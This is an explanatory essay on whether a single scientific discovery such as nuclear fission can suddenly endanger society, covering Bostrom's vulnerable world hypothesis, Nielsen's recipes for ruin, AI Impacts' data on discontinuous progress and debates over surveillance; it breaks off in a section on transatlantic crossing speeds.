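# Can a single scientific advance suddenly endanger society? The evidence on abrupt technological change and dual-use discovery

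## What it means for one discovery to bring sudden danger

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, the uncharged particles of the atomic nucleus. The uranium nuclei had split, which nearly all physicists had thought impossible. Less than seven years later, in August 1945, the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two bombs powered by the same process.

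Philosophers, historians, economists and scientists have since argued over what the episode implies for other fields. Their main question is whether a single discovery can by itself suddenly endanger a whole society, or whether fission was an exception. They also ask how often technology advances in jumps, and whether anyone can hold back a discovery that has both good and harmful uses.

### Four kinds of jump

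The word "breakthrough" covers four different events. A jump in knowledge lets people conceive of or calculate something they could not before. A jump in performance is a sudden rise on a measured scale, such as explosive energy per kilogram. A jump in usable capability occurs when someone becomes able to build and use the technology. A jump in danger is a sudden rise in the harm that a society must expect or guard against.

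Knowledge, performance, usable capability and danger can each jump without the others, as an ordinary front-door lock shows. Suppose a locksmith notices a flaw in a common model and works out on paper how a shaped strip of metal would open it. Knowledge has jumped, but if nobody can file the strip finely enough, every door is as safe as before. If an engineer builds a drill that cuts hardened steel at ten times the old speed but weighs two tonnes, performance has jumped, but the drill is of no use to a burglar. Usable capability can jump without a new idea when a factory starts to sell a cheap tool based on a trick that locksmiths have known for fifty years. If every household on the street has also fitted a bolt, the danger hardly changes. Danger can jump while the burglars' knowledge and tools stay the same, because a housing company has put the same weak lock on ten thousand doors.

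Fission produced all four jumps, but on different dates and for different people. The jump in knowledge took a few weeks around New Year 1939. Performance jumped on 16 July 1945, with the first test explosion in New Mexico. The United States had a usable weapon that summer, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. The danger reached the people of Hiroshima with the bomb, but for most of the world it grew over the following years as the arsenals expanded.

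### Fission and the chain reaction

Enrico Fermi's group in Italy had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. Every nuclear change then known moved an atom one or two places along the periodic table, so Fermi thought his experiments had produced new elements just beyond uranium. According to *Energy from Nuclear Fission*, by the physicist and historian David Kaiser (2020), the chemist Ida Noddack objected that Fermi had not tested their chemistry thoroughly, and almost everyone ignored her. Hahn and Strassmann did the chemistry and found barium. Barium has 56 protons in its nucleus and uranium has 92, a difference too large to be explained by a move of one or two places.

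The physicist Lise Meitner, Hahn's colleague until she had to flee Germany that July, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out what had happened. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, Meitner and Frisch (1939) compared a heavy nucleus to a drop of liquid. An attractive force holds the drop together, while the positively charged protons push one another apart. In uranium, these forces are so nearly balanced that one extra neutron can set the drop wobbling until it divides and the two halves fly apart.

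Kaiser reconstructs a rough estimate of the energy stored in a nucleus. Two protons of charge e at a distance R repel each other with an energy of about e²/R. A nucleus with q protons has on the order of q² such pairs, so it stores about (qe)²/R, where R is now the radius of the nucleus, about 10⁻¹² cm. A chemical reaction typically moves a single electron across the width of an atom, about 10⁻⁸ cm, so its energy is about e²/R with that larger R. With q at about 100, the nuclear energy is greater by a factor of 100² × 10⁴, or a hundred million. The 100² comes from the number of charges repelling one another, and the 10⁴ from their being ten thousand times closer together.

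Splitting the drop releases only part of this stored energy. Each half has half the charge and about 0.8 times the radius, so it keeps (½)² ÷ 0.8, or roughly 0.3, of the original energy. Together the halves keep about two thirds, and about a third is released. Meitner and Frisch estimated the yield at about 200 million electronvolts per nucleus. Physicists use the electronvolt to measure the energy of single particles, and chemical reactions typically involve between 1 and 10 electronvolts.

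MIT's *Nuclear Overview* (2015), a set of lecture slides, puts the energy from burning one carbon atom at 4 electronvolts, so one fission releases as much energy as burning fifty million carbon atoms. A uranium atom weighs about twenty times as much as a carbon atom, so the ratio falls to two or three million for equal weights of fuel. According to the slides, a large power station uses 6,750 tons of coal a day or 3 kilograms of uranium. Conventional explosives store less energy per kilogram than coal releases when it burns in air. If every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 split, the energy released would equal that of roughly 20,000 tonnes of TNT.

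A large store of energy is harmless as long as nobody can release it quickly. Physicists had known for decades that radioactive elements give off nuclear energy, but nobody could change the rate. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the subject, dismissed the hope of extracting this energy as "moonshine". As the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk in some annoyance, and thought of the chain reaction, in which each event triggers more than one other, so the total grows exponentially. He did not yet know of a nuclear reaction that would do this.

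The discovery of fission was such an event. When a neutron splits a nucleus, an average of 2.5 neutrons come out, according to Infoplease's *Nuclear Fission*. Let k be the average number of these that go on to split another nucleus. One fission then leads to k fissions in the next round and kⁿ after n rounds. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power reactor. If k is 2, the reaction can split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium in about 80 rounds, which take around a millionth of a second.

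The value of k depends largely on how many neutrons escape. Neutrons escape through the surface of the material and cause fissions inside it, and since volume grows faster than surface area, a larger lump loses a smaller share of them. The critical mass is the least fissile material, in a given arrangement, that sustains a chain reaction. The type of atom also matters. Physicists in the United States later showed that the fissions they observed came from the rare uranium-235, not the common uranium-238, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear fission discovered*. Bostrom writes that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or of uranium enriched in uranium-235, both of which are very difficult and expensive to make. Meitner and Frisch explained in their letter why the nucleus splits, but they discussed none of this, not even a chain reaction, and making a weapon still required a great deal more.

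### Suddenness, warning and double purpose

One measure of how sudden an advance is comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical trends, defines a discontinuity as a departure from a past trend and measures its size by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrive at once. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

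The size of a discontinuity depends on the measure used. AI Impacts estimated that nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive. The group found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence was weak. Penicillin, which most people would call a sudden advance, produced no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis. A discontinuity is primarily a jump in performance, so one cannot infer a jump in danger directly from it.

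Lead time is the interval between the first sign that a danger is possible and its arrival. Its length depends on what counts as a sign. Hiroshima came almost twelve years after Szilard's walk but less than seven after Hahn and Strassmann's result. Lead time protects people only if someone uses it, so it also matters who has noticed the sign. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission* records that Szilard wrote to the financier Lewis Strauss about a "very sensational new development" on 25 January 1939. The American government's committee on uranium first met that October, with a budget of $6,000.

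What a society can do with the time depends on the offence–defence balance, which is whether a given piece of knowledge or technology helps attackers or defenders more. The flaw in the lock is useful to both the burglar and the lock-maker, and the outcome depends on whether people replace locks faster than burglars learn the trick. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when somebody discovers an easy means of destruction, and closing when protection becomes reasonably affordable or people lose the ability to make the means of destruction. He suspects that no technology may be able to protect against nuclear explosions, in which case an easy way to produce them would leave the world permanently vulnerable.

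"Dual use" has two senses, which writers sometimes conflate. The older sense covers knowledge or equipment with both civilian and military uses. Fission is the standard example, since the same isotope of uranium fuels power stations and bombs. The broader sense, now common in biology, covers anything that anyone could use for both good and harm. A study of how a virus spreads between animals may be dual use in this sense even if no army is interested in it, because it could help both a vaccine designer and a lone attacker. The broader sense includes far more research, and a government cannot manage the risks just by monitoring what other governments buy.

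### Three answers

Bostrom argues that a single discovery could be enough to endanger society. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, most of them beneficial and some mixed, and asks what would happen if one were a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He worries about a finding that "suddenly democratizes mass destruction", as nuclear fission would have done if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. He regards it as an open question whether such a technology exists, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes "recipes for ruin", which are simple, immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to govern. He points out that the Hiroshima bomb would seem absurd to anyone who had never heard of nuclear weapons, because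 it destroyed a city by driving together, fast enough, two inert lumps that were each small enough for one person to carry. Only new understanding made this believable, and Nielsen sees no reason to assume that physics and chemistry hold no more such surprises.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano think a discovery is ordinarily one input among many. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* Hanson describes innovation on the largest scale as many small, fairly independent steps, with a rare bigger one that barely moves the overall curve. One of his reasons, given in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, is that academic progress measured by citations is not lumpy in any field. Christiano argues, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that whoever can build a remarkable thing today could probably have built a slightly worse but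 still valuable version a little earlier. His argument is about artificial intelligence, but it draws on evidence from technology in general, such as the smooth curve of British economic output through the Industrial Revolution. Both men allow for large jumps and treat nuclear weapons as an exception.

The question may also have no general answer, because the same discovery can be deadly in one setting and harmless in another. Nielsen once thought that the laws of physics and the existing level of technology settled whether a recipe for ruin exists, but he came to think that accidents of history matter too. For example, whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends in part on what immunity people already have. Politics can matter as much as biology. *A Brief History of Existential Risk and the People Who Worked to Mitigate It* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) cites an estimate that up to 56 states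 have at some time been able to start a nuclear weapons programme, and only ten have ever built the weapons. President Kennedy had expected perhaps 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s. The physics was available to all the capable states, so something else held most of them back, whether treaties, cost, alliances or lack of interest.

### What evidence there is

Bostrom and Hanson disagree less than they seem to, because Hanson describes the typical innovation and Bostrom describes the worst one. Even if a thousand technologies develop gradually, one exception could still be catastrophic. Thought experiments can show that such an exception is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Researchers can estimate a rate by counting past discontinuities, but only for jumps in measured performance. AI Impacts also deliberately picked trends that looked likely to jump, so its figures are at best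 a loose upper limit for technology in general.

Historians can trace the development of the atomic bomb almost week by week, but it is only one case, and a world war sped it up. In biology, case reports describe researchers who published work that others thought dangerous. Where no attack followed, the work may have been harmless, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. Trials in which volunteers attempt a task using published knowledge come closest to measuring usable capability, but they don't measure how many people outside the laboratory would want to try. Cases that are still unfolding show how people behave before they know the outcome, but we can't yet tell who was right.

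Bostrom observes that no civilisation seems to have been destroyed by its own inventions, and attributes this to luck. The historical record would look the same if there were no such inventions to find, so more historical research can't settle which explanation is right.

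## Theory: could one discovery be enough?

Bostrom bases his case on a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", in which a nuclear bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery. He works through what would have happened if Szilard had discovered such a device in 1933, and generalises from this example in the rest of his argument.

### Easy nukes

Szilard would first try to keep the method secret, as he did in reality with the chain reaction. Few physicists would agree to stop publishing without knowing why, and telling them would spread the idea. Meanwhile, ordinary progress in physics would bring the method within reach of any inventive student. Suppose he and Albert Einstein persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government could not explain the ban, so the physicists who lost their jobs would speculate about the reason, and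 some would guess correctly. One of them might show off by telling a colleague, or publish the secret in protest. Scientists abroad would also discover the method on their own.

Bostrom links these leaks to the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can act alone, someone probably will, even if nearly everyone thinks it unwise, because the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about acting. If a hundred people know the secret and each independently has a 3% chance of publishing it, the chance that all stay silent is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

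Controlling the materials would be no easier. No modern society can do without metal. A government could ban glass and seize batteries, but broken panes would remain for decades and some people would hide their batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities, and governments would respond with informants, constant raids and summary executions. In his pessimistic version, society would break up into warring factions until nobody could build the bomb any more, and the danger would return when people relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

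In this scenario, a jump in knowledge would lead to jumps in usable capability and danger within days, because the materials are already in every house. The real bomb was difficult to build because of the fissile material, and the energy was cheap by comparison. Nielsen calculates that an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT releases about 4 trillion joules, or about a million kilowatt-hours. That much electricity costs around $50,000 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Using a published estimate of the cost of the B83, a large American bomb, he finds that it delivers the same energy for about $8,000. The price of energy therefore does not guarantee that large explosions will always be expensive.

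### The hypothesis and its conditions

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In his urn metaphor, this means that at least one of the balls is black, the colour he gives to those that destroy civilisation.

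The semi-anarchic default condition has three features, and Bostrom thinks the present world has all of them. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop virtually every attempt by a small group to do something that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states believe their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result.

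Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He estimates that such a death toll, as a share of the world's population, would be more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world output fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to identify outcomes bad enough to justify drastic prevention.

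### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom classes easy nukes as a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If a few hundred of them each destroyed one city, they would devastate civilisation even without cooperating.

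The more harm a technology does in a single use, the harder it can be to make and still endanger civilisation. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one bulky, low-yield atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a disease that killed billions, one success would be enough, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

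A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors, usually states, a strong incentive to cause mass destruction. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each expect to retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could find all the other's submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever attacked first would have escaped nearly unharmed, and each side would have had to fear that the other was about to attack. This scenario is plausible, since Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when his forces knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

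In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming" in which the climate responds to carbon dioxide several times more strongly than it actually does, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C. No single driver or farmer could cause the disaster alone or prevent it by stopping. He suspects that half the world's population would do such damage for a personal gain of less than 1% of their income.

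A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that nobody sees coming. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a particle accelerator starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Scientists predicted that the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the error was in this calculation and not in the wartime calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

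The chance of such an error can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in 10,000 such analyses has a serious flaw, and the true risk in those cases is one in a hundred. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

Easy nukes and the strangelet accident each depend on a single discovery, but the safe first strike needs several technical conditions to hold at the same time, and a climate disaster of this kind would build up over decades. The hypothesis refers to a set of capabilities, so it could be true even if technology never advanced suddenly. Hanson and Christiano's evidence that innovation is usually gradual therefore does not refute it, though it is relevant to how much warning people would get.

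Bostrom worries that a dangerous discovery may leave very little lead time. He imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The lead time could then be hours or days.

### Recipes for ruin

Easy nukes break the laws of physics, so a critic could dismiss them as fiction. Nielsen offers another example, meant to obey those laws: a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in inert magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to split carbon dioxide and use its oxygen to keep burning. If somebody made a little oxygen and a strong spark, the grains could catch fire despite their coating, and the fire would spread across the sands.

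The inhabitants of such a planet would find the danger absurd until they understood a good deal of chemistry, after which anyone could start the fire. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry and suggests that someone do the detailed calculations. The example still illustrates how a vulnerable world could look safe to the people living in it.

Experts can misjudge this sort of danger too. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said of the atomic bomb that it "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives". Fundamental physics may also be incomplete. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Kent (2026) considers it plausible that experiments will reveal physics beyond quantum theory, including new types of measurement. Kent has bet a colleague one case of wine against a hundred that physics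 will go beyond the standard theory of quantum measurement by 2040. At those odds, the bet is worth taking if he thinks the probability is above about 1%. The possibility of new physics is a reason to expect surprises, but most surprises in physics have not been weapons.

A common reply is that if a catastrophe were easy to cause, it would already have happened by chance. People have used this argument against the possibility of ice-nine, the fictional form of water in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes every ocean it touches. They say that if water could do this, it would have done so in the past few billion years. Nielsen accepts that the argument has some force but thinks it overlooks how many arrangements of molecules there are. A person who understands water can go straight to the promising ones instead of trying them at random, as natural processes do.

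The argument from chance is strong when the same experiment has occurred many times in nature, but it is weak when a weapon requires an arrangement that does not occur without design. For comparison, a combination lock with twenty dials of ten digits each has 10²⁰ settings. Someone who had tried one setting every second since the Earth formed would have covered about one in seven hundred, while a locksmith who knew how the mechanism worked might open it in an afternoon.

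Nielsen proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis as an alternative to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. Nielsen thinks there is a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses, so he does not define his as the exact negation of Bostrom's. He says that he implicitly believed this hypothesis for most of his life, and that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious without arguing for it.

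No ordinary experiment could show which hypothesis is right, because both cover all possible future technologies and nobody can examine more than a tiny part of those. If someone invented a cheap way to end civilisation, that would refute the friendly view, but it would not prove that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen thinks people can still judge how plausible each hypothesis is from what they know about fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

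### What a clean record is worth

The most natural evidence for a friendly world is that civilisation has survived many inventions. Suppose for now that each draw from the urn has the same probability p of being catastrophic, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n draws is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, the risk is about 10% over 1,000 draws and about 63% over 10,000.

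The same formula also gives an upper bound on p when all n draws so far have been harmless. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, which statisticians use as a 95% upper bound because a larger p would make an unbroken harmless record surprising. After a thousand harmless draws, the bound is 0.3%.

In the worst case, where the risk per draw equals the 0.3% bound, the chance of a catastrophe would be 26% over the next hundred draws and 95% over the next thousand. A statistician who initially treated every value of p as equally likely would put the risk over the next thousand draws at about one half. Counting inventions more finely would not lower these estimates, because it would increase the numbers of past and future draws in the same proportion. Past success is therefore weak evidence about a future as long as the past, though it is good evidence about a much shorter one.

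The bound also assumes that past draws resemble future ones. Bostrom remarks that the urn must be tubular, because people can reach some technologies only after others. Early inventions such as the flint axe could not have destroyed civilisation, so including them in n makes the record look more reassuring than it is. If only the inventions since 1900 are comparable, n is much smaller and the bound much looser.

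Survivorship also makes it harder to estimate p from the historical record. Suppose p is one in 10,000 in a thousand worlds and one in 200 in another thousand. After a thousand draws in each world, about 905 of the safer worlds and about 7 of the more dangerous ones remain. If a catastrophe leaves nobody alive, historians in all 912 find the same record, with no catastrophes in it. They would have found it whatever the value of p, so on this reasoning they cannot use it to work out which kind of world they live in.

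Not everyone accepts this. One can also reason that a survivor chosen at random from the 912 worlds would be in a safer one 99% of the time, so being alive is evidence of safety. Philosophers disagree about whether people may treat themselves as randomly chosen survivors. Until they settle this, nobody can take the 3/n figure at face value for catastrophes that leave no witnesses.

This difficulty largely disappears for smaller catastrophes. A disaster that met Bostrom's threshold could leave 85% of humanity alive to record it. The absence of such disasters is therefore evidence, but only about the kinds of technology people have already invented.

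People also survive near misses and can report them, but experts interpret these events differently. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a list of nuclear near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also notes that the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought such a war was always very unlikely.

Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball in the urn and research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out", but this follows only if people keep drawing from every part of the urn and the risk does not fall fast enough. If each draw carries the same risk p, the chance of disaster after n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. At a constant risk of 10% per century, civilisation has a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost none of lasting ten thousand. If the risk starts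 at 10% and halves every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerable world is not necessarily doomed, because people could leave the semi-anarchic condition in time.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom's paper, Hanson questions the common claim that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, computers and other technologies. He says he has yet to see a data series that shows this trend for any of them. He also warns that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that planning around very unlikely extremes may lead to poor decisions about everything else. A missing trend counts against a gradual rise in danger. It is weaker evidence against a sudden one, because no one could have foreseen Hiroshima from a chart of deaths from explosives up to 1938.

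Nielsen's planet makes a catastrophic discovery more than a logical possibility, but we can't estimate p from a thought experiment. That requires evidence about how often real technologies have advanced abruptly and how hard it has been to turn knowledge into weapons.

### Choosing what to draw

In the simplest version of the urn, people can't tell what colour a ball is until they draw it. Bostrom knows this is unrealistic. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands might join some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others. He also replaces the single hand with many prospectors, who reach in for money, glory and citations.

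If there are clues, people can act on them. Bostrom proposes differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against such threats. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier access to bomb material. He would promote better ways of detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes.

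The proposal can work even if people eventually invent everything possible, because the order of inventions still matters. If a technology carries a 1% risk of catastrophe per month until a defence is ready, having the defence a month earlier removes about one percentage point of risk. Scientists often say that if they don't do the work, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that work that didn't make a discovery happen any sooner would be a waste of time and money.

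In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could hold back particular technologies. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his view that technologies are so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would work. As evidence he pointed to attempts to keep military science separate from open science, which he judged had succeeded for perhaps five years at most. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but less serious for Bostrom, who hopes to delay some inventions until protection is ready, because five years might be enough for that.

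In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply written for the journal that published Bostrom's paper, the astronomer Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up on foresight too soon. He proposes mapping possible technologies before anyone develops them, to show which ones depend on which and where the dangers lie. A car looks hopelessly complicated to most drivers, he argues, but a good mechanic can repair it without knowing every part, because he roughly understands how the parts work together. Engineers develop technologies step by step from related ones, so Ćirković expects that experts could map them too.

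He anticipates the objection that the task is too complex, and answers with famous predictions of impossibility that proved wrong. Auguste Comte, for instance, thought nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. These examples also count against him, because the makers of the map would have to avoid misjudging what people will be able to do, as Comte did despite his education. In early 1933, a careful map based on the views of leading physicists would have marked nuclear energy as a dead end.

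A map could also help attackers. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he refused to describe one way of making a crude bomb because it was so simple. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out the design. Knowing that a simple method existed was enough of a clue for him, though a builder would still have needed plutonium.

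### Defences from the same urn

Critics who favour rapid progress object that people also draw protective technologies from the urn, and these can change how dangerous the other draws are. A vaccine can make a deadly disease manageable, and a richer society can afford more protection of every kind. Suppose the urn holds one dangerous ball and its antidote. Someone who draws them one at a time has an even chance of drawing the dangerous ball first, while someone who draws both at once always has the antidote. On this view, more researchers working faster would make the world safer.

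The argument assumes that a discovery is put to use as soon as it is made. A vaccine, for example, protects nobody until it has been manufactured and given to people. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while defenders may have to keep protecting billions of people everywhere. If research went twice as fast, dangerous discoveries would come twice as often. The time between discovering a weapon and discovering the defence might halve, but factories and clinics would not necessarily work twice as fast.

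The critics are right that nobody can judge the danger of a technology in isolation. Nielsen makes a similar point about fire, which is much easier to manage in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and building rules. But the argument for speed also requires every dangerous technology to have an affordable antidote, and nobody has shown this. Bostrom notes that differential development offers no lasting solution where protection is much harder than destruction.

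### Policing and world government

Since people may be unable to avoid every black ball, Bostrom asks what would protect a world that had drawn one. He thinks only extremely effective preventive policing would protect it from easy nukes. His illustration is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this system would cost less than 1% of world output. Domestic surveillance would do little to prevent a safe first strike, because that danger comes from governments. Preventing one would require global governance strong enough to stop states from using the technology.

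Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until a threat was visible before building a surveillance system of this kind. The system would take years to build, and international agreements can take decades. During the Cold War, all sides accepted that nuclear war was a real danger but achieved only limited disarmament.

Many critics think a world government with total surveillance would be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. Governments have killed their own citizens on an enormous scale, and this one would have no rivals and leave its victims nowhere to flee. It would also want the most powerful weapons for itself, to keep control. Ćirković adds that oppression could create more people who want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after a mob beats her father to death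 in the Cultural Revolution. The existence of such people would seem to justify more surveillance, which could produce still more of them. His evidence is mainly a novel and studies of totalitarian ideology, so the effect is plausible but conjectural, and nobody knows how large it would be.

Ćirković proposes reducing the number of such people by opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalising those they have influenced. Bostrom doubts that this would achieve much against easy nukes. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one such person or thousands. If the number needed is spread evenly across four powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, halving the supply covers only about 0.3 of a power of ten, so it makes a difference in about 7.5% of cases. Ćirković replies that even this would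 buy time.

Bostrom concedes much of the criticism. He warns that a world government could become a single point of failure and that surveillance could help despots stay in power. He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds one reason for stronger policing and governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Nielsen hopes to design surveillance that suppresses catastrophic risks, with safeguards strong enough to leave people at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", but he has not worked out how to build it.

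An inequality expresses the disagreement. Let v be the chance that a civilisation-destroying vulnerability opens during the lifetime of a surveillance regime, r the share of that danger the regime would remove, and t the chance that the regime causes a comparable disaster. The regime reduces the total danger only if v × r is greater than t. If v is 10% and r is one half, the regime increases the total danger when t is above 5%. Nobody has a well-founded estimate of v, and the history of dictatorship gives little reason to assume that t is small.

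Bostrom's more modest proposals are easier to defend because they carry far less risk of tyranny. He suggests background checks for staff in certain biological laboratories, and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that fewer people need their own machines. Measures like these can be worth adopting even if v is well below 1%, but they protect only against dangers that somebody has thought of.

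## Theory: why some advances come as jumps and most do not

A black ball in Bostrom's urn would be an extreme jump, but the metaphor does not explain what causes jumps. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, lists four features of nuclear weapons that may explain their abrupt arrival: a new source of energy, a threshold that a weapon must pass before it works, an idea that came late, and a sudden rise in spending. She finds another cause in the history of Atlantic crossings, where steady progress in range led to a jump in speed.

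### A gap in nature

Some jumps in performance come from physics. Grace (2015), in *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, compares how much energy various materials store per kilogram. Her figures include these:

| Material | Source of energy | Megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | Chemical | 3 |
| TNT | Chemical | 4.6 |
| Coal | Chemical | 24 |
| Petrol | Chemical | 44.4 |
| Hydrogen | Chemical | 142 |
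| Tritium | Radioactive decay | 583,529 |
| Uranium | Fission | 80,620,000 |

Hydrogen, the best chemical fuel on her list, stores about 50 times as much energy as gunpowder. The next material up, a radioactive form of hydrogen called tritium, stores 4,000 times as much as hydrogen fuel. Bomb-makers could not have used tritium as an intermediate step, because it takes about twelve years to release half its energy and nobody can speed that up.

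Grace suggests that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones because they draw on the strong force, which binds the nucleus, while chemical reactions draw on the electromagnetic force. In Kaiser's estimate, the energy of fission comes instead from the electrical repulsion between tightly packed protons. On either account, chemists could not have reached nuclear energies by improving TNT.

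A gap in nature doesn't guarantee a jump, because the first device may exploit it poorly. Grace notes that jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to take the speed record beat it only narrowly, and jet cars then kept improving. The first atomic bombs also used their fuel inefficiently. They released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, roughly 1/4,000 of what the same weight of pure uranium could deliver. They still outperformed every chemical explosive because the gap was so wide.

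### A minimum workable size

Grace argues that bomb-makers could not have started with a weaker nuclear bomb. To make a nuclear bomb weaker for its weight, a designer could use less fissile material, shrink the bomb so that the casing makes up more of it, or hold the material together less firmly. Each change means fewer neutrons hit other nuclei, and below the critical mass the chain reaction doesn't start. She thinks that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on weapons every year, they would have gone straight from having no nuclear weapons to having powerful ones.

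In a comment on Grace's article, the writer Gwern objected that nuclear weapons can be almost arbitrarily small. The American Davy Crockett had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT, less than some of the mines that armies dug under enemy trenches in the First World War. A bomb made with plutonium from ordinary power reactors may also "fizzle", meaning the chain reaction starts too early and blows the bomb apart before it releases much energy.

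Another commenter replied that Grace's claim concerned energy per kilogram, not total energy. The complete Davy Crockett round weighed about 35 kilograms, so even this weapon released as much energy as nearly 300 times its weight in TNT. The commenter also said that a weak weapon comes first only if it is easier to make than a strong one. The Davy Crockett entered service in 1961, after American designers had sixteen years of practice, and reactor plutonium is available only after someone has built reactors. In 1945 fissile material was so scarce that nobody had much reason to use it in a weak bomb. Weak nuclear weapons were therefore possible, but they were not the easiest kind to build first.

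### A threshold on another scale

Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic, and passenger liners had gradually become faster over about eighty years. Aeroplanes had existed since 1903, but early ones flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Engineers made planes faster as they extended their range, but the added speed had no effect on the record for crossing the ocean until planes could fly that far. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the average speed of the fastest liner.

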